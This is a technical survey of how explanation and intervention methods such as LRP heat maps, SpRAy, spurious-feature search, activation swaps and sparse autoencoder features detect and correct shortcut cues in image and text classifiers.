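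Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) revealed a shortcut in how a Fisher vector classifier recognized horses. LRP passes the score back through the model and divides it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. A neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag from the same online picture collection. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

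Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from labeling it "horse" but barely changed the neural network's output. Adding the tag to a photograph of a sports car made the classifier label it "horse".

### Sorting heat maps into groups

An engineer who looks at only a few heat maps could easily miss a tag that appears in one picture out of five. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps of a whole class.

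1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of the class and shrink it to 20×20 values.
2. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
3. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are.
4. Show the groups to a person.

The third step uses a matrix $L = D - W$. $W_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not, and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose three maps are all linked to each other and two more are linked as a pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the groups, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08, but the large jump to the third still shows that there are two groups. The researchers look for such a jump in the eigenvalues of a rescaled version of $L$.

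SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping scene. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this was a check on SpRAy rather than a discovery.

Both classifiers recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump were apparently just easy for it to recognise. Without the maps, it would be easy to conclude wrongly that both classifiers used the hurdles, because a cue can accompany success without causing it, as with the spectrum and animal detection.

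### Plain borders around aeroplanes

SpRAy found a small group of the neural network's "aeroplane" heat maps that highlighted the padding at the top and bottom of the image. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Around an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue strips. People had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this pattern.

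The researchers then made the pictures square in five other ways, all of which lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures. Random noise in the strips lowered it most and sky blue lowered it least, as one would expect if the network had learned to look for a plain, sky-coloured border. Plain strips also raised the "aeroplane" score of pictures without aeroplanes.

That is good evidence that the strips affect the score, but they matter less than the tag did. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network does not mainly depend on the strips to recognise aeroplanes.

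### Chest X-rays from two sources

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied a shortcut with more serious consequences. Several research groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. The groups' positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

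DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did no better. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't help either, so a mismatch in the labels doesn't explain the loss.

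Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained image-editing networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, a genuine sign of disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

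An editing network learns what distinguishes two collections of X-rays, which may not be what the classifiers use. The classifiers reliably gave the edited X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so they must respond to something in the edits. But each edit changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them the classifiers respond to.

The researchers therefore changed one feature of the X-rays at a time. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region up to the top border, where it tends to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds. This is strong evidence for both cues. The evidence for the diaphragm and the heart is weaker because it comes from heat maps.

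Explanation tools are still useful when networks are tested at a new hospital, because a good result on outside data can depend on a shortcut. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues tested failed at new hospitals, but the team found that some shortcuts could still work there. The difference in patient position existed in both datasets, so a network that used it would keep that part of its accuracy at the new hospitals. Networks could also tell a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help wherever COVID-19 was more common in one sex.

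### A search through all of ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for "harmful spurious features", cues that are enough to produce a class's label when the object is absent. Its main example is a bird feeder that networks label "hummingbird".

They started with a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 activations, and each one, multiplied by its weight for a class, contributes to that class's score. For the training pictures of one class, the researchers used principal component analysis to find groups of contributions that rise and fall together. The score of class $k$ is then

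$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where $c_k$ is the same for every picture and $\alpha_l(x)$ is what component $l$ adds in picture $x$. For "hummingbird", one component matched the 15% of training pictures in which the feeder is visible.

The researchers made a feature visualization for each of the 128 components that varied most. Each visualization started from a plain grey image, and the total change to its pixels was limited. They kept the ten components whose visualizations the network most confidently assigned to the class, although the visualizations had not been optimized for that. One researcher then looked at each visualization alongside the five photographs that most activated the component, with heat maps for all six images. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the visualization mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the photographs consistently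 showed the same object, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the class's own object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 components. A second person checked them and removed those they disagreed with, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

That number depends on the judgement of two people, but Neuhaus and colleagues also confirmed the cues with a test that does not. They used the components to find real photographs that contained the cue without the object, and showed them to four ImageNet networks. The networks gave the label of the missing object. For example, they labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder and "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers report that most of the cues carried over to a wide range of classifiers, though not every network picks up every cue. Errors by these other classifiers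 are more informative than those of the original network, because its own components had helped to choose the photographs.

Feature visualization did much better here than in most of the tests described earlier. One likely reason is that each picture shows a single component, so the bird is less likely to obscure the feeder. Adversarial training also helps, because the same procedure would produce meaningless noise on an ordinary network.

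The components can also be used for a simple correction, called SpuFix, which subtracts whatever a spurious component adds to a class's score. If the feeder adds 5 to a "hummingbird" score of 12, and the next class has 9, the corrected score is 7 and the prediction switches to the next class. Neuhaus and colleagues transferred SpuFix to other networks by finding the direction in each one that best tracks the original component. The correction consistently reduced reliance on the cues and hardly affected test accuracy.

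### SpRAy on harder cues

Delzer and Bender retested SpRAy in April 2026, along with five ways of correcting a network once someone knows its shortcut. They used five datasets:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: is a person smiling? The shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- CelebA Blond: is a person blond? The shortcut is the person's gender.
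- Camelyon17: does a tissue sample contain cancer? The shortcut is a colour difference between two hospitals.
- Follicles: how mature is an ovarian follicle? The shortcut is its size.

The Follicles dataset was too small to resample. The researchers made two versions of each of the other datasets, with 1,000 pictures for training and validation. The cue pointed to the right class in 98% of pictures in one version, while in the second version it was rare in one class and evenly split in the other class. A ResNet-18 trained on the nine datasets relied heavily on the shortcuts.

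SpRAy had to sort the pictures by shortcut cue. It sorted Squares almost perfectly, but the researchers got usable results for only five of the nine datasets, and none for gender. In one version of CelebA Smiling, ten pictures without a smile had the bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 pictures in that group, but only six belonged there.

SpRAy had more trouble with the watermark on the faces than with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Each horse photograph either had a tag or didn't, whereas every face had a watermark of some strength, and there were only a few exceptions for SpRAy to group. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced their results.

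SpRAy sometimes grouped pictures by something else, such as the background colour in CelebA Blond or a black bar across some tissue images. The researchers did not test whether these were false alarms or real shortcuts that arose by chance when they selected the pictures.

### Which corrections worked

The table shows accuracy averaged first over the four combinations of class and cue, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones, and then over the nine datasets.

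| Correction | What it does | Accuracy | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of each combination | 69% | 1 of 9 |
| Group DRO | Trains further, with more weight on combinations that do badly | 71% | 0 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from a hidden layer | 75% | 0 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for sensitivity to that direction | 79% | 2 of 9 |
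| CFKD | Adds generated pictures that correct the network's mistakes | 84% | 6 of 9 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is built on an explanation tool. An image generator changes a picture just enough to flip the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if a smile classifier changes its answer when a watermark becomes bolder, but the person still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the picture to the training set with its original label.

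The ranking probably overstates CFKD's advantage a little. The other four corrections received the true cue labels, but CFKD had a teacher that could evaluate thousands of new pictures, four for every original. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, whereas an engineer would need an expert to evaluate the pictures.

The corrections also failed in different ways. DFR had little effect when the network already classified all its retraining pictures correctly, because there was almost no error to learn from. Delzer and Bender had taken these pictures from the original training set, and DFR would probably have done better with new ones. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on Follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. CFKD did not change average accuracy on one version of Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

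Choosing the settings was a more general problem, because outside Follicles each rare combination had just two validation pictures. A network that gets only half of such pictures right has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search over many settings will often select a network that did well by chance. The study also covers only one network design, two-class tasks and one intended shortcut at a time.

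### Several patterns in one dataset

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, from August 2026, looks for groups of similar heat maps by comparing three networks. The first is the network being audited. The second predicts a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, and the third does the same task as the first but was trained on data balanced for that attribute.

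For each picture, the method divides the three heat maps into a grid and ranks the cells. It removes from the audited and attribute networks' rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking predicts, then correlates what is left. A high correlation suggests that the audited network uses the same regions as the attribute network, for reasons that the task doesn't explain. Each cell's contribution to the correlation gives a shortcut map, and swapping the roles of the attribute and balanced networks gives a task map. The method then groups pictures with similar pairs of maps.

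On five datasets of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions, the groups had different spatial patterns and different error rates. An auditor could therefore start with the groups that contain most of the errors. Masking the task regions substantially lowered accuracy, which suggests that the task maps mark evidence the network needs. Suppressing the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally reduced the differences in performance between groups of people. Because this intervention changed both kinds of region at once, it doesn't show how much the shortcut regions matter by themselves.

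A bright cell in the maps may be one that both networks give little weight, because a cell contributes positively whether both networks give it more weight than expected or both give it less. Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons, as a network that detects smiles and one that detects lipstick would both use the mouth.

The method requires the auditor to name the attribute and have labels for it. It can help find where a known attribute affects the decision, but it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of.

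### Describing a classifier in words

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that a classifier returns, which may be all that a customer of a commercial service gets. It does not require a named cue or access to the network's internals.

The method is a version of activation maximization that searches through descriptions instead of pixels. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. The method compares this probability with a running average of earlier results, then gives the language model written feedback on whether the description is improving and whether to make a large or small change. It also keeps the words from the most successful descriptions and uses the best of them to explain the class.

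Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ImageNet, CelebA and Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background predicts the kind of bird. They report that its descriptions were competitive with those of methods that have access to the network's internals. The descriptions also revealed spurious correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA, and the researchers used them to reduce the bias.

The image generator is a weak point, as it was for earlier feature visualizations, because it can add cues that are not in the description. An auditor can more easily check a cue that is in the description. If the description of "hummingbird" includes "feeder", the auditor can generate images of feeders without birds, or better, photograph some, and see whether the classifier labels them "hummingbird".

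### What made these cues easy to find

The tag, the blue strips, the side markers and the feeder each have a definite place in the picture, and a person can name each in a word or two. None is a texture on the object or a faint pattern across the whole frame. In each case the researchers also compared many pictures, and then changed or removed the cue, or found it without the object. Those tests didn't require a heat map, but the explanation tools gave the researchers the idea of what to test, which an engineer who doesn't know the cue lacks.

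It also helped that the cue was missing from many pictures of the class. Suppose a cue adds an amount $a$ to the score in a share $p$ of a class's pictures and nothing in the rest. The variance it causes is

$$a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

For a feeder in 15% of the pictures, this is about $0.13\,a^2$. It would be zero if every hummingbird picture had an identical feeder, because the feeder would then be part of the constant $c_k$. Neuhaus and colleagues' components could not reveal such a feeder. SpRAy has a similar weakness. If every horse photograph had a tag in the same corner, the maps could form a single group, and no group would stand out, although anyone who looked at a single map would see the problem.

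### How many went unseen

Neuhaus and colleagues could have missed harmful cues in the 767 ImageNet classes where they found none, because the labeller could mark only objects that were not part of the class's own object. The labeller could not mark a zebra's stripes, a colour cast or a narrow band of frequencies. Their search did find cues that an earlier search of all of ImageNet had missed.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays put together by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. This shows that a classifier trained on COVIDx could use these cues, but not that any particular classifier does. If one did, a heat map would have no particular spot to highlight.

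Experiments with planted cues can measure how often a tool misses one. For natural shortcuts, the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population might help estimate how many remain unfound. Suppose one search of a network finds 40 shortcuts, a second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second search found half of the first search's 40, so if the searches are independent, its 30 should be about half of all the shortcuts. The total would then be about 60, of which the two searches have found 50.

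Two searches based on heat maps are not independent, though. If the network also used 100 diffuse cues that neither search could detect, the estimate would still be 60, but the true number would be 160. Combining a heat-map search with a frequency search would cover more kinds of cue but could make the estimate far too high. If the two searches found only two cues in common because they detect different kinds, the same calculation would give 600.

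## Replacing activations inside the network to measure cue use

Editing a picture can show that a classifier relies on a cue, but not where in the network the cue takes effect. Researchers can also change the activations a picture produces without editing the picture itself. This tests reliance more directly than reading information from the hidden layers, because networks hold a lot of information that doesn't affect their decisions.

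### Shape that a network encodes but does not follow

Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks, showed them cue-conflict pictures, and trained linear classifiers on the activations to identify either shape or texture. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, these classifiers identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures, compared with 6.25% by guessing. Yet AlexNet itself classifies the pictures by texture more often than by shape. In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging, the classifiers identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures. Shape became harder to identify in the layers closest to the output.

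Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested whether an object's whole outline can be recovered from a classifier's last-layer activations. They froze the classifier, trained a small readout network on those activations to mark the object's pixels, and measured how much the marked region overlapped the true one. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8%, close to the 82.2% that the same architecture scores when all its weights are trained on the task. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored 58.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 76.4%, lower than the ImageNet-trained network, even though it follows shape far more often in the cue-conflict test.

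Some of that outline may come from texture, since a readout can locate a dog by its fur. This doesn't work on stylized photographs, where the ordinary network's overlap was 45.7% and the stylized network's was 60.3%.

Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of ResNet-50's 2,048 last-layer units encode each cue, by checking which units respond alike to two pictures that share a shape or a texture. They attributed 349 units to shape and 692 to texture. After training on stylized images, the counts were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. These counts are rough because the formula always gives each cue some share of the units, and because two stylized copies of one photograph share their small contours as well as their overall shape. Even a BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares, which can't relate distant parts of an outline, gets 276 shape units.

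Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled the cues completely by using artificial pictures, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. A linear readout recovered the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. That network had learned no rule linking colour to a label, so being able to read a cue doesn't by itself show that the network uses it. Training the network to classify one cue made the others harder to read, but readout accuracy for them stayed above chance.

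A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures. One cue was easy to extract, and the other was hard but matched the label 90% of the time. The network preferred the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The easy cue stayed fairly readable even when it did not predict the label, while the hard cue was readable only when the network relied on it. A successful readout of an easy cue is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, though a failed readout can be informative.

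The toy classifier's unused background is a special case of this gap. More generally, suppose the class score is $w\cdot h$, where $h$ holds the last hidden layer's activations, and a cue shifts $h$ by a vector $d$. A readout can detect a large $d$ whatever $w$ is. An intervention that removes the cue measures the resulting change in the score, $-w\cdot d$, which is zero if $d$ is perpendicular to $w$.

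### Swapping signs between two pictures

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, moved Oppenheim and Lim's phase swap from the pixels into the hidden layers. An ordinary activation is a single number, so its only "phase" is its sign. The hybrid combines the magnitudes from picture A with the signs from picture B:

$$\tilde h_A = |h_A|\,\operatorname{sign}(h_B)$$

If three units have the values 3, −1 and 2 for A, and −0.5, −4 and 1 for B, the hybrid combines A's magnitudes with B's signs to give −3, −1 and 2. The remaining layers compute an answer from the hybrid, and Yıldırım recorded whether that answer matched A's class or B's. The test used 2,488 pairs of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, so guessing would match B's class 1% of the time.

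Two of the four networks are standard. Of the other two, GFNet filters its activations by frequency, and PRISM2D uses complex numbers, whose phase is an angle. The table gives the results for the last block of layers.

| Network | What B supplies | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Hybrids labelled as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Signs | about 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | Signs, before the rectifier | about 93% | 88% |
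| PRISM2D | Angles | about 78% | 76% |
| GFNet | Signs | about 78% | 75% |

The networks recognised B from these hybrids almost as often as they recognise ordinary pictures. ViT already followed the signs in its first block, while ResNet-50 did so only in its last few blocks. Giving every picture the same average magnitudes barely changed the accuracy of ViT, GFNet and PRISM2D, but randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%.

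Yıldırım concludes that all four networks converge on a code in which sign or phase carries the class. Simple geometry may explain much of this result. If two sets of activations are unrelated and each is normally distributed around zero, the expected cosine between the hybrid and the sign donor is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, while the cosine with the magnitude donor is about 0. The hybrid therefore points mostly towards the sign donor, and a linear readout would tend to give it the sign donor's class in almost any network.

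Yıldırım reports cosines of 0.7 to 0.8, acknowledges that geometry inflates them, and relies on the predictions as evidence instead. But the predictions depend on the same geometry. A useful control would be to rotate the activations at random, swap the signs and rotate them back. If the predictions still followed B as often, the signs of individual units would have no special role.

### A swap that changed nothing

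In ResNet-50, the first version of the test showed no effect because Yıldırım swapped the signs at a point between blocks, after a rectifier (ReLU) had set every negative activation to zero. This left no signs to swap. Moving the swap to just before the rectifier produced the 88% in the table.

Someone who ran only the first version could easily have concluded that ResNet-50 doesn't use this information. An experimenter who finds no effect should therefore first check how much the intervention changed the activations.

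In the successful swap, once the hybrid passes through the rectifier, B determines which units are active and A determines how strongly. The late blocks' output therefore depends mostly on which units are active. This is consistent with another result: ResNet-50's accuracy fell to near chance when the rectified activations were replaced with their average over many pictures, which also erases the pattern of zeros.

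In one ResNet-50 experiment, Yıldırım swapped only each channel's average over all positions, just before the network computes those averages itself, and 93% of the answers followed the donor picture. This result follows from arithmetic, because the final layer receives only these averages and so received exactly what the donor picture would have produced. The 93% is the network's ordinary accuracy. The same swap had almost no effect in earlier blocks, which is more informative because it suggests that class information depends on spatial patterns until late in the network.

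None of this identifies a visual cue, because pictures A and B differ in shape, texture, colour and background. Yıldırım calls the link between signs and the texture–shape debate only a loose analogy.

### Following a background through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, replaced only the activations at the location of a known cue. They used two datasets with built-in shortcuts, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto landscapes. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and the background and a second object each match the car's label 95% of the time.

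The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the network on a picture and on a copy without the cue, and save the activations from both runs.
2. At one layer, overwrite the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the class scores.
4. Repeat this separately for every layer.

Write $h_l^+(u)$ and $h_l^-(u)$ for the activations at layer $l$ and position $u$ with and without the cue. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies within the cue's own area $Q$:

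$$L_l=\frac{\sum_{u\in Q}\lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert}{\sum_{u}\lVert h_l^+(u)-h_l^-(u)\rVert}$$

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the score that the replacement undoes. If $z^+$ is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, $z^-$ its score for the copy, and $z_l$ its score after a replacement at layer $l$, then

$$W_l=\frac{z^+-z_l}{z^+-z^-}$$

For example, suppose the "waterbird" score is 8 with the water and 3 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 4, $W_l$ is 0.8. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, $W_l$ is 0.1. By the late layer, most of the water's influence has moved to positions outside the water.

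Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in" and count it when $W_l$ is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row.

| Dataset | Network | Cases with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 91% | 0.61 | 85% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93% | 0.57 | 89% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86% | 0.66 | 80% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89% | 0.62 | 83% |

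Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last. The percentages cover only pictures in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. Neither replacing activations at random positions nor using a copy with a different background of the same kind reproduced the pattern. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

There is fairly good evidence that a cue's influence spreads beyond its location. The evidence that locality falls before withdrawability is weaker, because the choice of thresholds makes that order more likely. Locality counts as fallen once it drops to half its starting value, while withdrawability has to drop to 0.2. If both fell from 1 to 0 along the same curve, locality would still reach its threshold first.

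Some of the lock-in in ViT is also unavoidable. A standard ViT computes its answer from the class token, which Wang and Lu never replace, so replacing patches after the last block can't change the answer. Yıldırım warns about the same problem in the ViT experiments.

The result is more surprising for ResNet-50. Its class score is a weighted sum of averages over all positions, so at the last block $W_l$ is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the cue's own positions. If $W_l$ stays below 0.2 for a background, more than 80% of the background's effect on the score comes from the bird's positions. This is possible because the units at those positions also receive input from the background. In that case, Grad-CAM, which takes its map from this layer, could highlight the bird even though the water had raised the score.

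For most background tests, Wang and Lu made the copy "without the cue" by replacing the background with one of the opposite kind, so water became land. This reverses the cue instead of removing it, which can exaggerate its effect. In the toy classifier, reversing texture changes the score by 6, while removing it changes the score by 3. They repeated the test with backgrounds chosen without regard to the label, and the depth of lock-in in individual pictures correlated at 0.79 between the two versions, so the choice of copy doesn't seem to drive the main result. They also measure only the predicted class's score. If removing the background lowered every class's score by 1, the cue would count as evidence even though no probability had changed.

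### Correcting the activations

Wang and Lu used their measurements to build a correction called Evidence Reset. For each picture it chooses a layer, deletes the activations at the cue's location and fills them in from the surroundings. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the network is least accurate.

Evidence Reset raised this from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The best competing training methods reached 91.0% and 72.1%. Evidence Reset has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a mask of the cue for every test picture. Using the same mask to remove the cue from the picture itself gave only 85.7% and 63.8%.

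Worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher when the correction was applied before lock-in than after it. Wang and Lu treat this as independent confirmation that lock-in matters. But they trained the correction only at layers before lock-in for each training image, so the lack of training at later layers could explain part of the difference.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

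All of these interventions require someone to identify the cue first. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this requirement in a text classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations $x$ of a small language model into features:

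$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to capture, which accounts for between 1% and 15% of the variance. To find the features that matter, the researchers used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each $f_i$ were zero. This left 67 features. After looking at texts that activated each one, the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set those to zero.

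They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, 50% in the gender column means the classifier's answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
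| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no biographies in which gender and profession were mismatched. Removing individual neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. They had first tried to judge the neurons by inspecting them, as they did the features, but found essentially none interpretable.

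This is the most promising solution so far to the problem of the unnamed cue, because a person only has to recognise the cue in a list. But gender is easy to recognise, and the researchers already knew it was a cue. A feature for a faint frequency pattern would be much harder to label, and the list leaves out the part of the activations in $\varepsilon$.

Later work has mostly improved the method on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for a subject area and raised the accuracy on professions by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly exceeded the original method with fewer features and much less computing time. Neither result shows that people can spot an unfamiliar cue, or that the method works as well on images. Common quality scores for sparse autoencoders often don't distinguish learned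 features from artefacts, so even a feature with an obvious meaning needs to be tested for its effect.

### Why not single neurons?

The main argument for sparse features is that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If an engineer set this neuron to zero, she couldn't tell which concept had mattered.

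Marks and colleagues also compared features with neurons on a grammar task, in which the language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors features, because a single error term can hold a lot of information. Crowdworkers rated the features significantly easier to interpret than the neurons.

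However, some neurons in language models respond to a single concept. If an image classifier has such a neuron for a suspected cue, an engineer could intervene on it without first training an autoencoder.

### States that no picture produces

An intervention can create combinations of activations that no real photograph would produce. Suppose two units $u$ and $v$ always have equal values on real photographs, and a later unit computes $\max(0,\,u-v)$. The later unit is always 0 on these photographs, so it never affects their classification. If an experimenter copies $u$ from another photograph but leaves $v$ unchanged, the later unit may become active and change the classification. The measured effect would then depend on a mechanism that the network never uses on real photographs.

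At ResNet-50's first block, 48% of the answers for Yıldırım's hybrids matched neither picture, which suggests that the swap had partly broken the computation. Wang and Lu reduce this risk by taking every replacement from a matched copy of the same scene, but the boundary between old and new activations can still be unnatural, like the edges between shuffled patches. Setting a sparse feature to zero is a milder change because most features are zero most of the time. Removing 55 at once may still produce an unusual combination, though.

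The need for a matched copy also limits the method as a search tool. To make one, Wang and Lu had to know that the background was the cue and exactly which pixels it covered. An engineer who doesn't suspect the background would first need something to suggest it, such as a group of similar heat maps or a list of sparse features.
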